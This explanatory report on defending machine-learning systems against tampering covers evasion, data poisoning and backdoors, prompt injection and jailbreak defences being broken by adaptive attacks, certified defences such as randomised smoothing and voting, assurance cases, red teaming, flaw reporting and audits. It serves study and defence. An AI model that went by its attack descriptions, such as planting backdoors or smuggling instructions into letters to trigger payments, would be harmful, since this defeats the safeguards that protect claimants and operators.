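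Defending a system against tampering can also obstruct people who are investigating it. One type of attack reveals whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, which could help someone decide whether to sue the company. Another extracts information about how a credit model works, and this may be the only way for outsiders to learn whether it uses race or gender. This kind of tampering is the easiest to justify because it reveals facts and need not change the system's decisions about other people, although anti-hacking law may still forbid it.

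Hiding from a system has less certain results. Albert and colleagues imagine a state that uses face recognition against peaceful protesters. The protesters wear masks, so the state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing and then glasses designed to mislead the software, and the state eventually identifies people by their eyes or the way they walk. Everyone is then under closer surveillance, including people who never tried to hide.

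The disguises may not work. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed pattern worn on a hat to defeat face recognition. It worked much less well on models other than the one it was designed for. A strange sticker on someone's forehead is also likely to attract attention.

Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to strengthen systems for governments that abuse human rights, and to build in features that record misuse or disable the product. They concede that similar voluntary measures have done little to stop abuses of commercial spyware. Their argument shows that making a system more secure does not always make the public safer, but it doesn't provide a way to protect dissidents who disguise themselves without also protecting robbers who do the same.

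### Artists' tools

Many artists object to companies training image generators on their work without permission. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that alters pictures in ways people can barely see. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may learn to draw something else when a user asks for a dog. The developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the results for one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator.

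Later tests were discouraging for artists. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, defeated several tools designed to protect an artist's style. *LightShed* (2025) focused on Nightshade, which the earlier paper had not, and its detector recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with more than 99% accuracy. Timing also favours the companies, because they can keep trying new methods on copies that the artist can no longer change.

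These tools may still make unauthorised copying more expensive, since a company has to find and clean the altered pictures. Artists also have a fairly strong moral case. They alter only their own work, it looks much the same to human viewers, and a company can avoid the damage by not training on it.

### Poisoning in protest

Protest groups try to damage models more broadly. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, tricks companies' crawlers into collecting bad training data. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies, according to Futurism.

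Much of the harm may fall on bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the largest AI companies filter their data heavily, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models with narrower training data and fewer checks. Data meant to poison ChatGPT could therefore harm a patient. DuckDuckGo, which r/poisonai embarrassed, lets its users turn off AI features altogether.

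Protesters also put false information in front of people who never agreed to take part. Most members of r/poisonai presumably knew that the rabies story was a joke, but someone who asked Search Assist whether the president was dead saw a plain answer with links to sources. Reliable outlets had little reason to report that Trump had not died of rabies, so the story may have filled a data void.

Nobody is accountable for the results either. The users who choose the targets are anonymous, whereas a company that deploys a harmful system can at least be identified and contacted. No one decides how much damage is enough, and no one can withdraw a false page once other sites or datasets have copied it.

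Robbie Fordyce, an academic Gray interviewed, compares these groups to brands that try to influence AI answers, and says the difference between poisoning and a brand campaign may depend on one's perspective. The techniques are similar. A peptide seller who poses as an ordinary forum member also deceives people, and does it for profit, but that is a reason to object to both practices.

Defenders of r/poisonai can say that it exposed a real weakness, which DuckDuckGo then promised to address. The reporter with the hot dogs exposed much the same weakness by inventing a harmless claim about themselves and then publishing how they did it.

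## Which technical defences come with a guarantee, and what does it cover?

A few defences come with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that tampering up to a stated size cannot change the model's output. Developers mostly rely on other defences, which have held up in tests but have no such proof.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the best-known defence against altered inputs, has no certificate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal, a low value of the robust target, as a minimisation over a maximisation:

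minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The maximisation is the adversary's search for the most damaging change, and the minimisation is the developer's search for parameters that withstand it. Bartoldson and colleagues alternated between the two on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 out of 255:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Work out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
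3. Bring any value that is now more than 8 from the original back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has had ten such moves.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

The ten moves make a training step take about nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one. Robust training also tends to reduce accuracy on untouched images. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel matched with ordinary ones, only two were more accurate on these images, by at most 0.4 percentage points. Under a weaker threat model for CIFAR-10, the average loss was 3.5 points instead of 7.6.

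If developers could find the highest loss that any allowed change could cause for every possible input, a low enough value would prove that no such change could fool the model. In practice, they can only approximate it by searching. Mądry and colleagues tested this search by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It reached similar losses each time, which suggests that it rarely misses much more damaging changes, though they acknowledge that isolated ones could still exist. Robust accuracy therefore measures resistance to the attacks tried and doesn't guarantee resistance to others. Bartoldson and colleagues note that it tends to be about one percentage point higher under one common attack than under AutoAttack.

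Resistance to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. In their worst results across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate for almost any image classifier. The operator makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class comes up with probability p, where p is more than one half, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

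R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof works because the noise around an altered image overlaps heavily with the noise around the original. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a flat decision boundary lying directly across the adversary's path. Even for that classifier, a change of size d lowers the top class's probability only to

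Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

In the example, a change of size d = 1.0 lowers the top class's probability from 99% to 63%, so that class remains the most likely. The probability falls to 50% when d reaches 1.16.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary limited to a size of 1.0 could change one value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 150,000 values, so a change of size 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by less than one step. Changing every value by 4 steps, the usual ImageNet limit, gives a size of about 6.1. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and shifts the colours under it by half the scale has a size of about 19, and the change from repainting a sign is larger still. The certificate does not cover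 any of these last three changes.

The radius has no meaning for text either, because a word can't be changed by half a unit of noise, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Adding new instructions to a page is also more than a slight change.

Certifying a larger radius lowers accuracy because the classifier has to work on noisier images. The figures below are for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

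| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The operator can only estimate p from samples, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. To certify a radius of 1.16 with 99.9% confidence, the classifier must give the same answer for at least 688 noisy copies. Even if it gives the same answer for 100,000 copies, the radius is only about 1.9. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical, and that thousands of runs per image are impractical. A newer method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times as fast.

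*LipNeXt* limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. If no class's score can move by more than the size of the input change, a lead of 2 over every other class guarantees, without sampling, that the answer stays the same for any change up to size 1. The method works on networks with a billion parameters, but its guarantee also covers only small changes.

Both kinds of certificate prove only that an answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), researchers have altered images by more than the certified distance and obtained valid-looking certificates for wrong answers. A certificate is therefore not evidence that an image is free of tampering.

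### Voting against poisoned data

Smoothing protects a finished model's inputs. For training data, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a certificate based only on a vote count. The developer divides the training records into separate shares, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Each record is in exactly one share, so inserting or deleting one can change at most one model and therefore at most one vote.

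Suppose the benefits office trains 1,001 models this way, and 551 of them classify a claim as honest while 450 classify it as fraudulent. In the worst case, each inserted record lands in a different share and changes one model's vote from "honest" to "fraudulent", which reduces the lead by two.

| Inserted records | Votes for "honest" | Votes for "fraudulent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | 450 |
| 50 | 501 | 500 |
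| 51 | 500 | 501 |

Inserting 50 records cannot change the result, whatever they contain, but inserting 51 might. A guarantee against 250 insertions requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so at least 751 of the 1,001 models must agree. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may fall into a different share.

The office doesn't need clean data to use this certificate. If up to 50 of its present records are poisoned, the vote would have come out the same without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger works only because of poisoned records. This works because the office counts the votes on the claim as submitted, with any trigger already in it.

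The proof requires the rule that assigns records to shares to use only the contents of each record. If the rule used a record's position in a list, inserting one record at the top could move every other record to a different share. Training also has to be repeatable, because otherwise a model's vote could change even though its data had not. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted each share and fixed the random numbers used in training.

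On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method could guarantee its answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. The guarantee covered 20 changes for a set of German traffic signs and only nine for CIFAR-10. Splitting the data into more shares gives more votes but leaves less data for each model. If a model needs 100 records to learn a task, 50,000 records are enough for 500 models, and even a unanimous vote then withstands at most 249 or 250 changes, depending on how the system breaks ties. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a conjecture that, if true, means no defence can do much better. Voting would be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from as few examples as possible.

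### Can a language model have a voting certificate?

Voting is harder when the output is text. A model chooses each token based partly on the tokens before it, so one changed vote early in an answer can alter everything after it. There are also so many possible answers that 500 models may write 500 different ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address this by having the models vote on one token at a time and continue from the winning token. They offer two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning cannot change the output, and validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output.

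The largest test used 50,000 examples of software tool use, divided into 500 shares of 100, with a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on each share. For the median request, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 models voting. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

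Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answering about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for ordinary conversation are much weaker. When data about which answers people prefer was split into 20 shares, plain voting guaranteed on average about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. In practice, voting gave more protection than was guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered, the most successful attack on a single model worked 48.9% of the time, compared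 with 5.7% for the same attack on the voting system.

These certificates cover only fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every copy. Extending the method to pretraining would mean training at least 501 language models from scratch to withstand 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model would give each of the 501 models about 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Giving every model the full 260 billion would take about 130 trillion tokens. Voting is therefore feasible for a narrow task with a modest fine-tuning set, but not for pretraining a leading general-purpose model.

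### Filtering the data

Without a certificate for pretraining, developers rely on measures that make poisoning harder. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups these measures by stage. Before training, developers can remove suspicious records. During training, they can reduce the influence of records that look unreliable, and afterwards they can check the model for signs of a backdoor.

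Filters usually look for records that differ from the rest in their wording, labels or the way a model represents them. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly removes 5% of clean ones. From a million documents, including 250 poisoned ones, it would remove 225 poisoned and about 50,000 clean documents. The remaining 25 poisoned documents may be too few to do harm. But an adversary who can guess the 90% figure can publish 2,500 documents instead, so that about 250 get through. One who knows how the filter works can write documents that look normal, and then the 90% figure no longer applies.

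Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that a planted preference survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including some built with full knowledge of the attack. They poisoned the whole fine-tuning set in their main experiments, so the result is more relevant to a dishonest data supplier than to a stranger who controls a few web pages. They recommend combining filters with audits of the finished model and provenance records, which show where data came from and who has changed it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) still describes preventing poisoning in large language model pipelines as an open challenge.

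### Why defences need adaptive tests

A defence without a proof is only as credible as the attacks it has survived. Many developers test a new defence with attacks that worked on older models. Those attacks may fail only because the defence has removed something they relied on, and a different attack could still exploit the model's remaining mistakes. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Real adversaries can adapt this way because they choose their attack after the defence is in place.

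In 2017 almost no papers proposing a defence for image classifiers tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. By 2020 nearly all did. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 peer-reviewed defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one. Most added no protection at all. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for a different defence. The 13 were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general.

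The same has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model break its developer's rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail, but not how hard it would be for a criminal to break them. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten prompt injection defences on five models, using an attacker that adapted based only on the system's visible responses. It found that fixed tests often overestimate protection, and that many defences are either insecure or make the assistant much less useful. Vague requests from users were especially risky.

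People may no longer have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues insisted they must. *AutoDojo* generates its attacks automatically, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can defeat published image defences on their own. Success is easy to check by measuring the model's accuracy on the altered images. If agents become good at this, developers could use them to test every defence before release, and adversaries could use them too.

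Using separate models to read input and to take actions depends less on such tests than robust fair training does, because it protects the system by withholding information from the model that acts.

### Are the problems getting harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes no colour value by more than 8 and the classifier gives the wrong label, and a computer can check both conditions. An attack on a chatbot may count as successful if it produces a "harmful" answer, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The adversary can also type anything, so there is no defined limit on the attack for a certificate to cover.

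Defences are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but this judge makes mistakes, and adversaries can fool it too. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness too, which is hard to define for a general assistant. Companies also update their models without notice, so other teams may not be able to repeat a test.

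In prompt injection, the attacker's goal is often clear, such as getting an agent to send an email, but the range of possible attacks is unlimited. A proper poisoning experiment requires training one model with the poison and another without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a leading model.

One reply that Rando and colleagues consider is that the old problems were easy to define because they were artificial, and researchers have finally turned to the real ones. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. The falling success rates of prompt injection against Claude models are consistent with both views, because they were measured on a fixed set of tests.

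A third reply is that several imperfect layers of defence may be enough. Evtimov and colleagues argue this from their work on deployed systems, because attackers in their tests seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. They therefore suggest that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs, and that developers aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Rando and colleagues agree that layers protect users, but warn that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test.

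The voting certificates are a partial answer to the claim that principled defences are out of reach. Ghitu and Wicker did not need to define harm in general, because a tool-using agent has a finite list of tools and every wrong choice can count as a failure. Their approach follows Rando and colleagues' own advice for scientific work, to study smaller problems with exact definitions. It is harder to apply to the systems most exposed to the public, such as search assistants, because their tasks are the least well defined.

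### What each defence covers

The table assumes that the developer has applied each method correctly.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Threat model | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing; it has a measured robust accuracy | Each colour value changes by up to a fixed amount, such as 8 of 255 | Stronger attacks than those tested, other kinds of change, poisoned data |
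| Randomised smoothing | The answer stays the same, with a stated confidence | The total change to the image is smaller than the radius | Stickers, repainted signs, replaced images, text, answers that were already wrong |
| Networks with limited sensitivity | The answer stays the same, with certainty | The total change to the image is smaller than the radius | The same as for smoothing |
| Voting by separately trained models | The answer to this input stays the same | Up to a stated number of training records inserted or deleted | More records than that, changes to the input itself, answers that were already wrong |
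| Voting on generated text | The stated tokens stay the same, or a listed harmful output cannot appear | Up to a stated number of fine-tuning records inserted or deleted | Poisoned pretraining data, prompt injection, harmful outputs not on the list |
| Data filtering | Nothing | Poison that looks unusual to the filter | Poison that looks normal |
| Training to resist prompt injection | Nothing; it has a measured attack success rate | The attacks used in the test | Attacks adapted to the defence |

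## How can an organisation show that its system resists tampering?

Certificates cover only narrow kinds of tampering. The benefits office therefore needs an argument that combines proofs, tests and everyday working practices if it is to persuade a regulator or a claimant that its whole system is hard to manipulate.

### What an assurance case contains

Assurance means giving other people good grounds to believe a claim about a system. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written assurance cases for safety. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes a common way to build one. The writer states the claim and the setting it applies to, chooses a line of argument and explains why it suits the claim, then works out the details and attaches the evidence.

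A claim such as "the system is secure" is too broad for any test to settle, so the writer of a security assurance case splits it into smaller claims until each one can be supported by a piece of evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives test results, monitoring reports and code reviews as examples. The writer also has to state assumptions, for instance that attackers cannot physically reach the machine.

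A good assurance case records any specific doubts that remain, which engineers call defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a claim that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI model offline within seven days. Part of the support comes from testing the emergency procedure, and the defeater is evidence that staff would not follow it under pressure. The developer could address this doubt with an unannounced drill. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, also warn of logical fallacies in assurance cases. One such fallacy would be to argue that a system resists tampering because nobody has tampered with it.

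### Five claims about one model

An organisation that says its model is accurate and fair under a particular threat model needs different evidence from one that says only that its model is accurate and fair. The benefits office's model flags claims for a caseworker to review. Suppose the office has blocked the phrase that used to get any claim past the model, and has added a language model to read claimants' letters. It now wants to make five statements about its system. All the figures are invented.

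| Claim | Evidence needed | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the model judges at least 91% of ordinary claims correctly | Results on 1,500 settled claims kept out of training | Investigators settled some claims wrongly, or next year's claims are different |
| Fairness: the fairness gap on ordinary claims is at most 0.07 | Results on about 2,100 settled fraudulent claims from each group, plus the honest claims | The same, and unfairness to groups the office did not measure |
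| Evasion: if fraudsters can write anything in the free-text box and have three attempts, the model still flags at least 60% of fraudulent claims in each group | Attacks by skilled testers who know how the model works | Cleverer wording, forged documents |
| Poisoning: for 90% of claims, an outsider who inserts up to 50 false training records cannot change the model's answer | A certificate based on voting, and checks on how many records an outsider could insert | A larger fraud ring, a dishonest employee |
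| Hidden instructions: no text in a letter can make the system approve a payment | A review of the code and permissions, and attempts to break them | A false amount that the model enters and a caseworker accepts |

The office has enough test data to support its promise on accuracy, but not yet its promise on fairness. Its model scored 92.9% on the 1,500 claims, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The measured fairness gap was 0.05, but it came from only 300 fraudulent claims and has a margin of error of about 0.08. The true gap could be as large as 0.13, so the office needs more settled cases before it can promise a gap of no more than 0.07.

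### Before launch

The office has to decide which attacks to defend against. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that machine learning researchers tend to declare a threat model, while security teams base theirs on what adversaries can do or have done. The office can ask its fraud investigators about attacks, but claimants may know about other dangers. Suppose an advice charity gives honest claimants a template letter, and fraudsters copy it. The office retrains the model on the frauds it has caught, and the model starts flagging everyone who used the template. The charity might foresee this when the developers would not.

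Burr and Leslie want affected people to help build the assurance case, partly because it would otherwise lack legitimacy. Zhou and Chen use a method from safety engineering that starts with an unacceptable loss, such as an honest family left without money, and works back to the actions that could cause it. Both approaches can reveal attacks that the developers overlooked, but not attacks that none of the participants can imagine. There is also little evidence for either approach. Zhou and Chen applied theirs to a system that shortlists job applicants, which shows that an organisation can use the method but not that it prevents attacks.

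Provenance records show who supplied each training record, and a cryptographic hash lets staff check that nobody has replaced the approved model. Hashes reliably detect changed files, but not records that were false from the start. If the model passes a fraudulent claim and nobody investigates, the claim may enter next year's training data labelled "honest". The office can avoid this by training only on claims that a caseworker has checked. Provenance also matters when the office states how much poisoning the system can resist, because a limit of 50 records gives little assurance if a fraud ring with 200 stolen identities can file 200 claims.

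To test how well the system resists evasion, the office has testers rewrite the free text in its 300 fraudulent test claims, with up to three attempts at each.

| Group | Fraudulent claims | Flagged before the attack | Flagged after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) |
| 1 | 100 | 85 (85%) | 60 (60%) |

The difference between the groups grows from 5 points to 15, which the ordinary fairness test could not have revealed. The result for group 1 just reaches the promised 60%, but with only 100 claims the true figure could be as low as 50%. The office must test more claims, improve the model or promise less. It should also test attacks on honest people, such as false tip-offs about claimants from one group. The poisoning experiments by Chang and colleagues are good evidence that such tests can find problems that ordinary tests miss.

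The office's own staff may share the developers' blind spots, so it should also pay outsiders to try to break the system, which is called red teaming. Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed products with full access and often found the weakness in the code that combined the outputs of several models. If a model that should reject invalid inputs lets one through, the later models process data they were not designed to handle. Making each model more accurate does not fix this. The office's red team should therefore attack the letter reader, the fraud model and the code between them, and try to trigger a payment with a letter. The best evidence for red teaming is that outside researchers have often broken defences that passed their developers' tests. If a red team fails, it shows only that the team could not break the system with the time and skills it had.

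### While the system is running

Limits on access slow the search for a weakness. Suppose one wording in 200 works as well as the old phrase did. If attempts are independent, a fraudster with three attempts has a 1.5% chance of finding one that works. A ring with 200 stolen identities has 600 attempts and a 95% chance, so the limit is only as strong as the office's identity checks. The limit also doesn't help once somebody has posted a working phrase on a forum. The evidence for limits comes mainly from Evtimov and colleagues, whose attacks seldom worked the first time. They also cite a proposed defence that detects and blocks the series of queries an adversary needs to estimate a model's gradient.

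Monitoring can reveal an attack that has already spread. Suppose the office receives 1,500 claims a week, in the same mix as its test claims, and the model normally flags 22.5% of them. If every fraudster began using a phrase that worked, that share would fall to 4.8%, and staff would notice at once. If one fraudster in 20 used it, the share would fall to 21.6%, a drop smaller than the usual random variation from week to week. Answers that keep changing can also be a warning sign. Evtimov and colleagues found that objects designed to fool a vision system did not fool it consistently from one video frame to the next.

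Caseworkers who review flagged claims can correct the model's mistakes about honest people, but they never see the fraudulent claims it passes. The office should therefore have them check a random sample of passed claims too. In a normal week, about 3 in every 100 passed claims are fraudulent, but if every fraudster used the phrase, 21 in 100 would be. The office can measure how reliable the caseworkers are by mixing claims with known answers into their work and counting the errors.

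Appeals can reveal that a system has wrongly stopped honest claimants' payments, but not that it is paying people money they are not owed, because those people have no reason to appeal. A sudden rise in successful appeals from one group could be the first sign that someone has poisoned the model against that group, provided that people know they can appeal and have help to do so.

If the office discovers an attack, it can roll back to an earlier version of the model. This removes the effect of poisoned records added after that version was trained, but it does not stop a phrase that also fooled the earlier version. If poisoned records arrived in March and staff noticed in September, every version trained in between is suspect. The office must also reopen the decisions those versions influenced and retrain on records it trusts. A timed drill would test whether staff can carry out the rollback,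 but not whether they chose a clean version.

### Why patching is harder than in ordinary software

When programmers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually fix the code and tell users which version is safe. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if security teams handled machine learning flaws the same way, giving each one a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that many organisations use to decide what to patch.

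They tried this with a flaw their own organisation, the CERT Coordination Center, had described: adversaries can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. Nobody knew how to remove the flaw. Gradient descent has no owner, so there was no supplier to ask for a fix, and companies had no simple scan for finding which of their products were affected. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity formula, because in a reasonable worst case the classifier might be controlling a car. Defences have improved since 2020, but none removes the flaw.

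Spring and colleagues found it easier to give useful advice about a single trained model. Other researchers had printed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular person detectors. A security team could respond by adding infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed one. However, numbering individual models would create many more entries, and researchers might be less willing to share their models if a number looked like a mark against their work.

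Retraining a model can also disrupt the systems connected to it. Evtimov and colleagues describe systems in which other code relied on the model's outputs following a certain pattern. Some had to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one had processed enough data, so a model with known weaknesses could stay in use for a long time. Retraining also changes decisions about people. If the benefits office's new model gave a different answer on 2% of the year's 78,000 claims, 1,560 claimants would be affected, most of them for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

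Evtimov and colleagues found it quicker to put separate checks in front of the model than to change it. The office could block a newly discovered phrase within the hour, though fraudsters could then reword it. More general checks often rely on models too, and developers have less data to train these than they have for the main model. In 2020, the standard dataset for detecting fake speech contained 18,000 recordings, compared with more than 65,000 in a dataset for transcribing speech.

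### Reporting flaws from outside

Customers and independent researchers find flaws that a developer has missed, but they need somewhere to report them. Research cited in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders' reports of flaws in ordinary software improved security and led companies to release patches much sooner. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be decades behind its software equivalent, and several of them had argued in a 2025 paper that in-house evaluation of AI is not enough.

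One study compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many researchers did not know which channels existed. Someone who discovers an attack that works on several companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately. Many companies pay for reports through bug bounty programmes, but some programmes are invitation-only, and many exclude bias and misinformation.

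Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting any kind of flaw, with only six required questions. Reporters can send the completed form to many developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would distribute reports by topic. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about one of its Llama models.

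Companies have a reason to resist sharing reports of flaws because they compete with one another. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with rivals, even when the same flaw probably affects both. People who report flaws want a short form, but developers want details such as the exact version of the model and how the person accessed it. Publishing a flaw that nobody can patch may help attackers for years. Software researchers usually warn the supplier first, but Spring and colleagues found that machine learning researchers tended to publish without doing so. A central store of unpublished flaws would be a target for attackers, so FLARE-AI does not keep the reports. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

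Researchers may also fear prosecution. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. On 20 January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne launched a framework through which organisations can offer similar protection to people who test AI systems (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). HackerOne says the framework removes legal ambiguity, but it can do so only where an organisation adopts it. Testing the benefits office's live system with an invented claim could itself be fraud, so the office would have to go further, for example by giving researchers a separate copy of the system to test.

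### What auditors need to see

Most of the evidence so far comes from the office itself, and a sceptical claimant might want an independent auditor to check it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which covers only a system's inputs and outputs. Black-box tests are unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors, and they reveal little about why a failure occurs. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's parameters to compute stronger attacks. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, documentation and internal test results.

 

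*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it shows how the real system behaves, works for any design and carries less risk than deeper access. How much more they need depends on what they are checking. The office's auditor can check accuracy and fairness with just the model's outputs and a set of settled claims. Checking resistance to evasion requires white-box access, because the system has to withstand testers who know how the model works. Checking resistance to poisoning requires the training records, and checking resistance to hidden instructions requires the code and permissions.

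Developers worry that deeper access would leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues add that an audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which might damage a company's reputation or make it legally liable. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

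Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards against auditors leaking a model. A developer could let auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the model, or host them in a secure room, much as nuclear sites host international inspectors. Contracts could bind auditors to secrecy, as in financial auditing. The developer's own employees may be a greater risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them. But Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet built a remote system both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and secure enough to stop someone reconstructing the model. Some backdoors are also provably undetectable, even to a tester with full access.

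An owner who knows which cases an auditor will use can make a system perform better on those cases than on others. The auditor should therefore choose the cases, draw them from live decisions and confirm that the audited model is the one in use. At the benefits office, an auditor could pick 300 of the past year's decisions at random and run those claims through the audited copy of the model. If the live system gave different answers from the copy on 1% of claims, the chance of finding at least one mismatch would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This check requires the office's decision logs as well as its model.

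## What do laws and standards require?

An assurance case is voluntary, but in the European Union the law will require the benefits office to produce much of the same evidence. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that certain systems must withstand. It doesn't set a numerical threshold for how well they must withstand them.

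### Three duties in Article 15

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, sets three separate duties for "high-risk" systems. Providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, must meet all three for as long as the system is in use.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level, and declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use | The model is right about 92.9% of settled claims |
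| Robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | A scanner garbles a date and the model still copes |
| Cybersecurity | Make the system resilient to unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance | Fraudsters type a phrase that gets any claim past the model |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use "robustness" to cover both adversarial and accidental causes. The Act puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, so a model's robust accuracy is mainly evidence for the cybersecurity duty, despite its name.

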